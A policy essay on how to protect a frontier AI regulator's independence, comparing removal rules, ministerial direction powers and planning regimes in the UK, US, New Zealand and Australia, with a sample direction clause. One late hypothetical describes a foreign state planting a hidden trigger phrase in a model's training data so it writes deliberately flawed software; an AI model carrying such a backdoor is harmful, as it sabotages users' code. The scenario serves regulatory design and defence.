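The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, to step down, according to Global Legal Post's *CMA's problems 'greater than one man'*. On Christmas Eve ministers had written to several regulators telling them to remove barriers to growth. Classic FM's *Chair of UK's competition regulator removed by government* (2025) reported that Bokkerink was effectively ousted, though the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said he had resigned, as did the government's written statement, UK Parliament's *The Competition and Markets Authority*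 (2025). Ministers therefore never had to prove one of the three grounds for dismissal, and there was no dismissal for a court to review.

They replaced him with Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business from 2016 to 2020. Gurr served as interim chair for 13 months before MPs held a hearing on his permanent appointment. At that hearing, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority* (2026), Liam Byrne asked how robustly Gurr would stand up to ministers when his predecessor had been "effectively removed". Byrne also raised an upcoming decision on whether to apply stricter competition rules to Amazon. Gurr said he wanted as much business investment as possible, subject to "absolute constraints" against harming competition or consumers.

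The MPs could not veto his appointment, as City AM's *Former Amazon boss to keep CMA chair* noted. They approved it with reservations and asked ministers to reaffirm the CMA's independence in individual cases, according to Mondaq's *Confirmation Of CMA Permanent Chair Highlights The Political Tightrope*. He began a five-year term in February 2026.

City AM also reported that the CMA cleared 36 mergers in 2025 and, for the first time since 2017, blocked none. This is only weak evidence that ministers got the softer regulator they wanted, because the CMA blocks few mergers in any year and a single year without a block could be chance.

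The statute could make ministerial pressure on a chair to resign more visible, although it cannot prevent the resignation. It could require ministers to tell Parliament within a few days, with reasons, whenever they ask a member to resign. It could also have the deputy chair take over automatically when the chair leaves, and limit any interim appointment to six months. Ministers would then gain less from a sudden departure, because their own candidate could not serve for a year before MPs had a say.

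### *Trump v. Slaughter*

American law used to allow much stronger protection against removal. Congress had allowed presidents to remove the FTC's members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

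On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The decision starts from the clause of the Constitution that vests executive power in one president. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that because a president cannot carry out every law alone, the officials who help must answer to the president, who cannot control them without the power to dismiss them.

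In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had upheld the same removal protection for FTC commissioners, describing the agency's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts rejected that description and overruled what remained of the decision. He identified three kinds of executive power at the FTC: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own proceedings, and suing in federal court for penalties.

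An AI authority with the powers in the FRONTIER Act would almost certainly fall under this ruling, because it would set binding requirements for safety frameworks and order developers to stop using models. Calling it an "independent agency" and giving it a bipartisan board would not change that.

Roberts defended the result as democratic because voters know whom to blame when one elected person controls the executive. He also argued that an agency insulated from the president often becomes more subservient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, objected that the ruling upset more than a century of practice, beginning with the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) reports that she listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt.

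Roberts's argument depends on voters knowing what the government has done. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, where the administration published neither its letters to Anthropic nor its testing framework. Under presidential control without disclosure, voters know whom to blame but have little information to judge whether the president deserves it.

**The Federal Reserve.** The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook remain a Federal Reserve governor while she challenged her removal. President Trump had tried to dismiss her over alleged mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority upheld the for-cause protection for governors because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the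 founding generation had kept largely free of presidential control. Before removal, a governor must also receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The justices did not decide whether the president had good cause to remove Cook.

The historical test weighs against a "Federal Reserve for AI", because the early republic had national banks but nothing resembling a regulator of computer models. Even if Congress copied the Federal Reserve's 14-year terms, the authority's leaders might not get the same protection from dismissal.

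### What an American drafter can still protect

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out several options for Congress: requiring Senate confirmation, prescribing the procedure for decisions, setting a quorum, or requiring more than a simple majority of votes. If a five-member AI authority needed four votes to act, three members from the president's party could not shut down a model without a vote from the other party.

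The president could still fire both opposition members, as President Trump did at the FTC. The remaining three could not reach four votes, so the authority could do nothing until the Senate confirmed replacements. The public would still be protected under a licensing system, because new models could not be sold without the authority's approval, but under a waiting period each model would go on sale when the time ran out. A supermajority rule can stop an administration from punishing a disfavoured company, but combined with a waiting period it also lets a president disable the regulator by dismissing two people.

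ControlAI's American brief, also called *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes a commission modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with staggered terms and a near-even party balance. After *Slaughter*, those features would still influence whom a president appoints, but would not stop a president from removing members.

Separating the testers from the enforcers now has an extra advantage in the United States. The Supreme Court left Congress free to create independent agencies to help with its own work, and distinguished investigating and gathering information for Congress from executive power. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. A model-testing institute set up like this could publish findings that embarrassed the White House. But it could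 not order developers to do anything, and a president might challenge any power it had to compel access to models.

Congress can also move decisions to people who are already protected from removal. Federal judges hold office for life, so ARI's plan to make officials go to court within 72 hours gives developers an independent decision-maker even if the president controls the regulator. A judge can review an order but cannot act on a danger that the regulator chooses to ignore.

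*Slaughter* did not settle whether a president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", whom a department head appoints and supervises. A chief model examiner might be one. Congress could require a president to notify it and give reasons before dismissing a member of the authority, as it does for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. But President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without the required 30 days' notice, so a drafter should not rely heavily on such a requirement.

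A drafter should also plan for a court striking down a protection against removal. In earlier cases the Supreme Court removed the unlawful clause and let the agency keep operating. Congress could therefore create a powerful AI authority that it meant to be independent, and end up with one that the president controls. A clause cancelling the authority's powers if it lost its independence would prevent that, but it would also leave frontier AI without a regulator. It would be safer to cancel only the powers most open to abuse, such as renewing an emergency order without a court's approval.

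None of this binds California or New York when they design their own agencies, because state constitutions govern how much control a governor has.

### Measuring independence

Political scientists have tried to measure how much protection an agency has. *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) scores 33 regulators on 21 questions about their legal rules. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no independence, to 1. The questions fall into five groups, and the overall score is the average of the five group averages.

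The table applies this method to ControlAI's American commission. Where the brief does not specify a rule, the table uses an assumed arrangement like the SEC's, including five-year renewable terms.

| Group | Scores for each rule | Removal only for cause | Removal at will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Term 0.60; appointment by president and Senate 0.75; no other office 1; renewable 0; independence not a condition of appointment 0; dismissal 0.67 or 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
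| Other commissioners | Same as the chair | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Relations with president and Congress | Independence stated 1; annual reports for information 0.67 and 0.67; only courts can overturn decisions 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Money and organisation | Funding from fees 1; shared budget control 0.33; own structure 1; shared staffing rules 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Regulatory powers | Sole regulator 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
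| **Overall** | | **0.71** | **0.67** |

Losing protection from dismissal, the central issue in *Slaughter*, lowers the score by only 0.04. The two dismissal questions together carry a fifteenth of the total weight, while the single question about regulatory powers carries a fifth. The method also scores each rule separately, although a president who can dismiss commissioners at will may not need a formal power to overturn their decisions. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* (2012), by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, addresses the weighting problem with a statistical model that estimates how much each rule reveals about an agency's overall independence.

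A higher score for formal independence does not guarantee that an agency will act independently. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Hanretty and Koop found that agencies with more formal independence tend to have more actual independence. Martino Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), which compared 16 Western European agencies, found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. These findings are compatible, since legal protection can help on average and still fail in particular cases. Neither study covered an AI regulator, and few of the industries in such research are as concentrated or as fast-moving as frontier AI.

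Actual independence is hard to observe, so researchers often use the turnover of agency heads as a proxy. For central banks, Alex Cukierman and Steven Webb (1995) counted how often a governor left within six months of a political transition. Bokkerink's departure from the CMA would not count, because Labour took office on 5 July 2024 and he left on 21 January 2025, about two weeks after the six months ended. A longer window would include his case but also more ordinary retirements, and no window would identify a chair who keeps the job by doing what ministers want.

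## Writing the minister's power to direct the authority

A minister who cannot dismiss a regulator's chair may still be able to tell the regulator what to do, usually through a ministerial direction, a formal instruction that the regulator must by law either follow or take into account. If ministers are to set the risk limit, they need some power to direct the AI authority, because otherwise the limit is only advice. But a loosely written power could let a minister choose which company's model goes on sale.

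A direction clause must specify who may give directions, on what subjects, and whether a direction can concern a single case. It must also specify how binding a direction is, whom the minister must consult, who may see the direction, and when it expires.

### New Zealand's ladder

New Zealand answers most of these questions for many public bodies at once. Its *Crown Entities Act 2004* sorts statutory bodies into three main types, with a different rule for each:

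- A minister can direct a Crown agent, such as the Civil Aviation Authority, to *give effect to* a government policy.
- A minister can direct an autonomous Crown entity, such as the national museum, Te Papa, only to *have regard to* a policy.
- A minister can do neither to an independent Crown entity, such as the Commerce Commission, which enforces competition law, unless another act allows it.

Suppose a minister directs an AI authority to put tests for biological weapons ahead of tests for cyberattacks. If the authority must give effect to the policy, it has to reorder its work. If it need only have regard to the policy, it has to consider it seriously but can keep its old order for good reasons. In that case, a court would mainly ask whether the authority had really considered the policy, not whether it had agreed.

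A direction to a Crown agent or an autonomous Crown entity must concern a policy that relates to the body's own functions and objectives. Even at a Crown agent, a minister cannot use the act to interfere with a "statutorily independent function", meaning one that the body's own statute protects from direction. A minister also cannot use it to require a particular act or result for a particular person. For example, the aviation minister could direct the Civil Aviation Authority to support a policy on drones, but could not order it to license a particular drone company.

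Both protections limit only directions given under the Crown Entities Act. A later statute could give a minister power over single cases, so a drafter should write the ban into the AI statute.

The minister consults the body, signs a written direction, publishes it in the official Gazette and presents it to the House of Representatives. If the direction has no expiry date, the minister must review it after five years but may leave it in force. Five years is too long for frontier AI. A direction signed in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would be reaching its first review now.

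A separate power lets the public service and finance ministers jointly direct groups of bodies, including independent ones, to follow common rules for purposes such as saving money. Each direction must cover a whole category or type of body, or at least three bodies with something relevant in common, so ministers can't easily single one out. It takes effect 15 sitting days after it reaches the House, unless the House rejects it. In its *Guidance directions to support a whole of government approach*, New Zealand's Public Service Commission says ministers should handle these directions collectively, partly to manage how many restrictions they place on arm's-length agencies.

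For an AI authority, the Crown Entities Act's levels of ministerial control are more useful when applied to individual tasks, although people usually describe them as applying to whole bodies. One statute could require the authority to give effect to the minister's risk limit and have regard to the minister's priorities, while leaving it free to decide whether a given model meets the standard.

### Four direction powers compared

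Britain and Australia have written separate direction powers for individual regulators. The table covers four bodies:

- Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, under the Online Safety Act 2023;
- the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), under the Energy Act 2013;
- the Bank of England, under section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998;
- the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), under its 2005 act.

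| | Ofcom | ONR | Bank of England | ACMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs | Secretary of State | Secretary of State | Treasury | Communications minister |
| Subject | Draft codes of practice | Any function | Monetary policy | Any function or power |
| Single cases | Cannot require a code to include a particular measure | Only in exceptional national security circumstances | Does not arise | Not for broadcasting and content |
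| Required consultation | None in the section | None in the section | Governor of the Bank | None in the section |
| Publication | Published and laid before Parliament, with a secrecy exception | Laid before Parliament, with a secrecy exception | Laid before Parliament | Gazette |
| Time limit | None | None | 28 days, or three months if both Houses approve | None |
| Recorded use | None listed for the year to 19 December 2025 | None listed for 2020–21 or 2024–25 | None by 2020 | 49 register entries from September 2005 to February 2025, under several acts |

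Ministers can direct the ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, on how it works, for example by ordering a review of its licence conditions. They normally cannot direct how it regulates a particular site. The UK Government's *Energy Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) explain that this limit stops ministers from overruling the regulator's expertise in individual cases. There is an exception for nuclear security in exceptional circumstances, because the government may know about a threat that the regulator does not.

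The same reasoning works well for AI. An intelligence service may know that a hostile group plans to steal a model, but it is less likely to know better than the examiners whether the model passed its tests.

Which minister holds the power also matters. According to the UK Government's annual report *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2025), the Department for Work and Pensions funded the ONR and appointed most of its non-executive directors, while the energy department could issue directions. ONR (2026) announced that its sponsorship, or day-to-day oversight within government, would move to the energy department from 1 August.

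The Department for Work and Pensions was an unusual choice to oversee a nuclear regulator, but it was not responsible for promoting nuclear power. The energy department wants new nuclear power stations built, and taking over the regulator puts it in a stronger position to press for approvals. The drafter of an AI statute could avoid this problem by requiring each direction to be signed by a second minister who is not responsible for attracting AI investment.

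**Ofcom.** The minister's power over Ofcom caused the biggest dispute of the four. Ofcom writes codes of practice that tell online platforms how to meet their safety duties. It must submit each draft to the minister, who can direct changes. An earlier version of the bill let the minister do this for reasons of "public policy", which could have covered almost anything.

Several parliamentary committees objected (Woods, Perrin and Walsh, 2023, *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill*). Ministers gave up public policy as a ground for direction. For most codes they now need exceptional reasons relating to national security, public safety, public health or foreign relations, unless an international obligation requires the change. Woods, Perrin and Walsh would still have preferred no power of direction at all, since ministers have none over the content rules that Ofcom sets for broadcasters.

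They also opposed a separate power to direct Ofcom in "special circumstances", which a minister could use to target one company. Carnegie UK (2023) had already complained that the power looked like an emergency power but did not require an emergency.

Three details of the final Ofcom power would cause problems if copied into a law on AI standards. First, the minister can issue a direction on the ground of "relations with the government of a country outside the United Kingdom". That ground is broad when most frontier developers are American, because a trade complaint from the US government might satisfy it. Second, the minister cannot make Ofcom add a particular measure to a code, but the section does not expressly stop the minister from making Ofcom remove one. Third, the minister can issue one direction after another, and the draft code goes to Parliament only once the minister is satisfied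 with it. An AI statute could allow only one direction per draft and set a deadline for sending the draft to Parliament.

So far these weaknesses seem theoretical. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Fourteenth Report on the Secretary of State's functions under the Communications Act* (2026) lists no such direction in the year to 19 December 2025. The documents it records for that year include two draft codes on protecting children.

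The Treasury's reserve power over the Bank of England is the most tightly written. The Treasury can direct the Bank on monetary policy only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The direction can take effect at once, but it lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approve it. Even with approval, it ends after three months. While it is in force, the Bank's statutory objectives for monetary policy are suspended, so nobody can blame the Bank for missing a target that ministers prevented it from pursuing.

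The Treasury also has an older and much wider power, from 1946, to direct the Bank in "the public interest". *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020), an article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, found no evidence that any Chancellor had used it. During the financial crisis of 2007–08, Alistair Darling wanted the Bank to lend more freely and asked officials whether he could force it to, and they told him it might be legally possible. Darling decided that a public row with the Bank's governor, Mervyn King, would be disastrous at such a moment.

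A wide power can also be a nuisance to the minister who holds it. In 1953 a member of Parliament asked the Treasury to direct the Bank to print banknotes with the Queen's portrait in time for her coronation. According to the article, a minister with only a narrow power can tell people who dislike a decision that the government had no control over it. A minister who could order the approval of any AI model would get requests from developers whose models had been rejected.

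The minister responsible for ACMA, Australia's communications regulator, issues directions far more often. The public register that ACMA's act requires, *Ministerial directions*, averages about five entries every two years. Most directions concern radio spectrum or telecommunications standards, and some only amend or repeal earlier directions.

Many of these directions require a rule without dictating everything in it. In February 2025 the minister told ACMA to write a standard for a register of the sender names that businesses use in text messages. The *Telecommunications (SMS Sender ID Register Industry Standard) Direction 2025* listed the standard's objectives, what it had to cover and what it could cover. An amendment followed in June. An AI minister could likewise direct the authority to write, by a certain date, a standard on protecting model weights.

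Other Australian directions show how a general rule can have an obvious target. Several cap how much spectrum one bidder may hold. The cap applies to everyone, but often only one or two companies are big enough to reach it. With so few frontier developers, almost any detailed direction on AI could also have an obvious target.

Australia's Parliament has also removed the power where it would be most dangerous. Under the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010*, the minister's general power to direct ACMA does not apply to its part in the scheme that makes digital platforms bargain with news publishers. ACMA decides which publishers qualify, and a minister who could direct that choice could reward friendly newspapers.

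### What an override should cost

The very different records of use suggest that ministers avoid giving a direction when it would be politically damaging. The difference does not show that ministers respect British regulators more than Australian ones, since setting a spectrum cap is routine work, unlike overruling a central bank.

In a 1992 model that *Executive Override of Central Banks* describes, the economist Susanne Lohmann argued that this expense can be useful. She found that society does better if a government can override its central bank in a severe shock, but only at a political cost. In simplified form, a minister will override when:

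L > c

Here L is what the minister expects to lose by letting the decision stand, and c is the political damage the minister expects from overriding it. A duty to publish reasons or a vote in Parliament raises c, so the minister will use the power only in serious cases. A secret direction does little political damage, so it needs another check, such as review by a judge.

A minister who wants a different decision can also telephone the chair, and will prefer to do so whenever the call would be less politically damaging than a formal direction. A strict direction clause can therefore increase informal pressure unless the statute also makes that pressure politically riskier for the minister.

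### Pressure outside the clause

Ministers can influence a regulator in many ways without directing it. The New Zealand Government's *Guide for Ministers Statutory Crown Entities performance levers* lists several lawful ones, including changing a body's funding, agreeing extra reports with its board and choosing who monitors it. In Australia, the minister uses a *Statement of Expectations* to ask ACMA, among other things, to support changes in government policy as best it can.

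These tools have proper uses, but they also affect how a regulator responds to informal requests. ACMA's minister cannot direct an individual broadcasting decision, but a member must be removed if the minister believes that the member's performance has been unsatisfactory for a significant period. A member who knows this may comply with an informal request without a formal direction.

A minister's right to withhold consent can be stronger than a right to direct. The UK Government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2021) lists no directions to the ONR for 2020–21, but it records that the ONR needed the minister's consent to issue two security documents. The minister consented both times. If the minister had not replied, the ONR could not have issued the documents, and there would have been no direction for Parliament to see. If an AI statute requires a minister's consent to anything, it should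 treat silence as consent after a fixed number of days.

The power to reappoint gives ministers another way to influence a regulator. In 2008 newspapers speculated for months about whether King would get a second term, after his disagreements with Darling and the prime minister, Gordon Brown. Brown agreed to it "with some reluctance", according to Darling's memoirs. Parliament later gave governors a single eight-year term. In 2015 the head of the Financial Conduct Authority resigned after the Chancellor, George Osborne, decided not to renew his contract. Neither case proves that a minister changed a particular decision, but both could have made later officeholders wary of displeasing ministers.

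In June 2026 American officials obtained a limited release of GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI for it. An American authority would be exposed to the same kind of request because the president could dismiss its leaders.

Outsiders can look for some signs of informal pressure:

- The board overrules its examiners without new evidence.
- A case stalls, or suddenly speeds up, after a meeting with a minister.
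- The authority's published reasons repeat a minister's phrases.
- A member loses a post soon after an unwelcome decision.

Each has innocent explanations, so a pattern is better evidence than a single case. Suppose an authority decides 20 applications in a year and its board overrules the examiners in four. Ministers had contacted the authority about five of the 20, including all four reversals. If contact and reversals were unrelated, the chance of this overlap would be 5 in 4,845, or about one in a thousand. That would justify an inquiry but would not prove pressure, because ministers tend to call about difficult cases, and boards are also more likely to disagree with their examiners on difficult cases.

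This calculation requires a record of the contacts. British law already requires the publication of minutes from certain meetings between the governor of the Bank of England and the Chancellor. When some Conservatives claimed that the Bank had coordinated its forecasts with the Chancellor before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, MPs on the Treasury Committee also obtained minutes of private meetings, which allowed them to check the claim.

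A minister's requests for information can also put pressure on the authority. If a minister asks for the file on a pending case, the authority will notice the interest, even though the minister may only want to prepare for questions in Parliament. New Zealand lets a Crown entity refuse such a request if answering would limit its ability to carry out an independent function in a particular matter. An AI statute should give the authority the same right.

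A log of contacts will miss conversations that nobody writes down and messages that reach the authority through a party donor or a developer's lobbyist. It also won't show when a chair guesses what the minister wants and acts on the guess. Publishing the examiners' recommendation beside the board's decision helps with this last problem, although examiners can also act on such guesses.

### A sample clause

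The following clause assumes that ministers set the risk limit and the burden of proof, while the authority decides whether each model complies.

1. The minister may direct the authority in writing to give effect to a stated risk limit or burden of proof, to write a standard on a stated subject, or to have regard to stated priorities.
2. A direction under paragraph 1 must treat all developers alike, whatever their nationality. It must not concern a particular developer or model, or single one out in practice.
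3. The minister must consult the authority first and publish its advice with the direction. The direction takes effect 15 sitting days after the minister lays it before Parliament, unless either House rejects it. The minister must review it within two years.
4. The minister may also direct the authority to suspend a particular model, or delay its release, if exceptional circumstances relating to national security make this necessary. The minister may never direct the authority to approve a model.
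5. A direction under paragraph 4 takes effect at once and lapses after 28 days. Both Houses, or a judge if the reasons are secret, may extend it once, to three months in total. The minister may not issue another on the same facts.
6. The minister must publish a direction under paragraph 4 with reasons. If this would harm national security, the minister must instead publish the fact that a direction exists and its date, and give the full text to the authority and to Parliament's intelligence committee.
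7. The authority must record every communication about a pending case from a minister, or from anyone acting for one, and publish the record with its decision. It may withhold secret details.

The delay in paragraph 3 comes from New Zealand's joint directions, the security exception comes from the ONR's statute, and the time limits come from the Bank's statute. Risk limits do not expire under this clause, because a lapsed limit would leave the authority with nothing to enforce. Paragraph 4 uses "necessary" instead of "if the minister is satisfied" because courts are reluctant to replace a minister's judgement with their own when a statute requires only that the minister be satisfied.

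The minister can stop a model's release but cannot approve it, because a mistaken delay costs the developer some weeks of sales, while publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. The minister could still misuse this power to hurt a company, so the power needs a time limit.

### The minister wants a domestic firm's model approved

A domestic company applies to publish a model's weights. Examiners estimate a 2% chance that the model exceeds the risk limit, and the minister's burden of proof allows no more than 1%. The company employs thousands of people, and the minister wants it to succeed.

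The clause rules out an order to approve the model or a special 3% cut-off for models trained in domestic data centres. The minister could raise the cut-off to 3% for everyone, but would have to publish the authority's advice and wait 15 sitting days, usually about a month when Parliament is sitting. Foreign rivals would benefit too. This is reasonable, since the minister would have to accept the extra risk openly.

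A disguised exception is harder to stop. The minister could set a 3% cut-off for models with a combination of size, language and intended use that only this model has. Paragraph 2 forbids this, but a competitor would have to notice the exception and persuade a court that it was one.

The clause protects least against informal pressure, such as a phone call from the minister to the chair. A chair who hopes for another public appointment might then ask the examiners to repeat the trial, and because such estimates are noisy, the second could easily come out at 0.9%. Outsiders can see what happened if the chair has logged the call and the authority publishes both estimates. But if the minister spoke to the chair at a dinner and nobody recorded it, the second test will look to outsiders like ordinary care.

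### The minister wants a foreign firm's model blocked

In the next case, a foreign company's hosted model has passed every test. A domestic rival will not be ready for another six weeks, and the minister is in the middle of a trade dispute with the foreign company's government.

Paragraph 2 prevents a general direction against foreign models, and a trade dispute is not a matter of national security. But a minister could argue, perhaps sincerely, that relying on a foreign supplier for hospital and banking software is a security risk. The authority would then have to suspend the model at once. The developer could challenge the direction in court and might win, but a 28-day suspension would already have covered two-thirds of the rival's delay. A court hearing within a few days would reduce the damage, as would a right to compensation when a minister acts without proper grounds.

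Sometimes a government has good reasons to exclude a foreign supplier for years. Britain excluded telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei under a separate power that lets ministers designate a supplier and direct network operators themselves. A similar power for AI would keep the decision in the minister's name. The authority could still report truthfully that an excluded supplier's model had passed its tests, and companies abroad would have more reason to trust its findings.

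The clause cannot prevent a minister from using another statute, as the US Commerce Department did with export law in June 2026. Parliament would have to expressly rule out those alternatives.

### The minister holds secret intelligence

Suppose an intelligence service learns from a source that a foreign state has planted a hidden trigger in a model's training data. When a user types a certain phrase, the model will write software with a deliberate flaw. The examiners have found nothing, but they would have to guess the phrase to find the trigger.

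The security exception exists for this case, and the clause works fairly well here. The minister can stop the release the same day and tell examiners with security clearance what to look for. If the examiners find the trigger, the authority can reject the model on its own evidence and no longer needs the minister's direction.

Keeping the direction secret is harder. The ONR's statute lets a minister withhold a direction but requires a note to Parliament giving its date. That works for a regulator with many sites. But if only one major model is due that week, the date identifies the model, and the foreign state may work out that it has an informer. The law could let a judge postpone the note until the suspension ends, but the public would not know before then that the minister had used the power.

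The developer also needs to know enough to repair the model, and it may be impossible to explain the trigger without exposing the source. The intelligence could be wrong, and although the judge and the parliamentary committee can test the agency's reasoning, they depend on the agency for most of the facts. Paragraph 7 helps a little because it creates a record that MPs can ask for later.

The direction ends after three months, whether or not anyone has found the trigger. The authority must then decide for itself whether the intelligence alone means the developer has not met the burden of proof. The statute should let the authority rely on secret evidence for this, and have a security-cleared lawyer argue the developer's side in a closed court.

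## Setting priorities and keeping plans current

In an ordinary year, most ministers influence a public body through a series of planning documents rather than by issuing directions. The minister publishes a statement of strategic priorities. The body's leaders respond with a multi-year plan, set targets for each year, and report afterwards on whether they met them.

The minister answers to Parliament for the priorities, and the authority's leaders answer for the rest. This works only if the plan follows from the priorities, and statutes vary widely in how firmly they require that. An AI authority's four-year plan may also be out of date after a year because the models have changed.

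### How existing bodies arrange the chain

| | Priorities | Multi-year plan | Yearly targets | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, online safety | Minister's statement, which Ofcom must have regard to | None required in response to the statement | Ofcom's Plan of Work | Yearly review of what Ofcom did because of the statement |
| Great British Energy | Minister's statement, which the company's plans must reflect | Company's strategic plan | Left to the company | Annual report, and an independent review at least every five years |
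| New Zealand Crown entities | Usually a letter from the minister | Board's statement of intent, for at least four years | Board's statement of performance expectations | Annual report, which the Auditor-General audits |
| Australian public bodies | For many regulators, a minister's statement of expectations | Corporate plan for at least four years, rewritten every year | Targets in the corporate plan | Annual performance statements |
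| US federal agencies | Statutes and the president's policies | Agency head's strategic plan, for at least four years | Annual performance plan | Annual performance report |

New Zealand's boards must replace their statement of intent at least every three years, and the minister can ask for a new one sooner. The minister comments on the draft, and the board must consider those comments. In Australia, the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 requires each body's leaders to give their corporate plan to the responsible minister and the finance minister, but neither has to approve it. The leaders rewrite the plan every year to cover the next four years, which suits AI better than a plan that stays fixed until it runs out.

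The US Government Performance and Results Act requires each agency to consult Congress and publish a new strategic plan in the year after a presidential term begins. The largest agencies also choose a few priority goals to reach within about two years and review progress every quarter. If an agency misses its goals three years in a row, the White House budget office has to recommend a remedy to Congress.

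Great British Energy, the state-owned company that invests in clean power, ties its plans most tightly to the government's priorities. According to the official notes to the *Great British Energy Act 2025*, the company's strategic plans must reflect the minister's statement of priorities, and the company must follow those plans and update them whenever the minister changes the statement. The energy department (DESNZ) asked for a plan within six months in its *Statement of Strategic Priorities to Great British Energy* (2025), and the company published one in under three months. Its targets for 2030 include at least 15 gigawatts of clean generation and storage, according to Prospect's *Great British Energy’s strategic plan includes promise on workers’ rights* (2025).

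Anyone can check a figure like that, although the first independent review is due by 15 May 2030, several months before the target year ends. A minister can reasonably give a state-owned investor this kind of instruction. An AI authority could also be required to reflect the minister's priorities in its plan, as long as the requirement did not extend to its findings about particular models.

### Whether the statement changed what Ofcom did

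Ofcom's arrangement is looser. Part 7 of the Online Safety Act, *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services* (2024), requires Ofcom to have regard to the minister's statement, explain within 40 days what it proposes to do as a result, and publish a review every year.

The first statement of strategic priorities for online safety took more than seven months to go from published draft to entry into force. According to DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety* (2025), the science department published the draft on 20 November 2024 and invited 38 organisations to comment. Twenty-one responded, and the department kept all five priorities and added some detail. The minister laid the statement before Parliament in May and brought it into force on 2 July 2025. Three weeks later, Ofcom confirmed that it agreed with the government's priorities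 in areas such as safety by design and transparency, according to MLex's *UK online platforms get Ofcom’s response to government safety priorities* (2025).

The Online Safety Act Network, a campaign group, called the reply a fairly thin collation of things Ofcom was already doing. Its *Response to Ofcom Plan of Work 2026/7* noted that Ofcom's draft plan for the following year mentioned "growth" 17 times but did not mention "safety by design", the minister's first priority. Ofcom's leaders answered that the statement informed all their work and that the plan was never meant to cover everything.

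Word counts are weak evidence, especially for a plan that also covers broadband and postal services. The growth language may itself show that Ofcom is following ministers' priorities, since they call economic growth the government's primary objective in the *Statement of Strategic Priorities for telecommunications, the management of radio spectrum, and postal services*, which also goes to Ofcom. A regulator with two statements can justify almost any choice by citing one of them, so an AI authority should get a single statement that ranks safety against growth.

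Ofcom's annual report for 2025/26 links a good deal of work to the minister's priorities, including age checks on pornography sites and action against a suicide forum. But the Online Safety Act already required the age checks, and Ofcom opened the forum investigation in April 2025, before the statement took effect. The draft had been public for months by then, so it could have influenced that decision. The report doesn't show what Ofcom would have done without the minister's priorities.

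A drafter could make the question easier to answer by requiring the authority to list what it will start, stop or do sooner because of the statement. The things it will stop matter most. *Making life safer online* (Griffiths, 2026) says that Ofcom's online safety regime covers more than 100,000 services and over 130 priority offences, so putting one thing first means leaving another until later. An AI authority would have far fewer companies to watch, but it would still have to choose between testing for cyberattacks and testing for biological weapons if it had examiners for only one.

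Broader evidence comes from the United States, where the Government Accountability Office has surveyed federal managers about whether they use performance information to make decisions. Reported use did not generally improve between 2007 and 2017, despite a 2010 law meant to encourage it, but it rose in the 2020 survey. Donald Moynihan and Alexander Kroll, in *Performance Management Routines That Work?* (2016), found that managers more exposed to the quarterly reviews reported using the information more. These are managers' own accounts, and agencies more inclined to use data may also hold better reviews. Still, frequent meetings about a few goals look more promising than another long document.

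The choice of goals also matters, because an authority with a target of finishing 95% of its model tests within 30 days can meet it by running shorter tests. It would need a second target to balance the first, such as a limit on the share of serious dangers that outside researchers find in models it has passed.

### A four-year plan for models that change in months

Parliament tried to give Ofcom some stability. DSIT's *Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety* (2025) explains that the minister cannot amend the statement for five years unless there is a general election, a significant change in government policy, or a conflict with Ofcom's general duties. The second exception is broad because ministers decide when their policy has changed. They can also announce new measures without amending the statement. In June 2026, less than a year after the 2025 statement took effect, Liz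 Kendall's *June progress statement* (2026) told Ofcom about a new package of measures, including restrictions on social media companies, while Ofcom was still implementing the existing law.

An AI authority's plan would be harder to keep current. Ball's efficiency figure, read as a fivefold gain each year, implies that the compute needed for a given ability falls 625-fold over a four-year plan. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would take 1.6 × 10²³ at the end, about a tenth of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3-8B. The trend is unlikely to hold that neatly, but even a twofold yearly gain would cut the compute needed to a sixteenth over the same four years.

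The plan should contain what lasts, such as the dangers the authority tests for, the staff it trains and the laboratories it builds. Compute thresholds and pass marks belong in a separate schedule that the authority can change without rewriting the plan.

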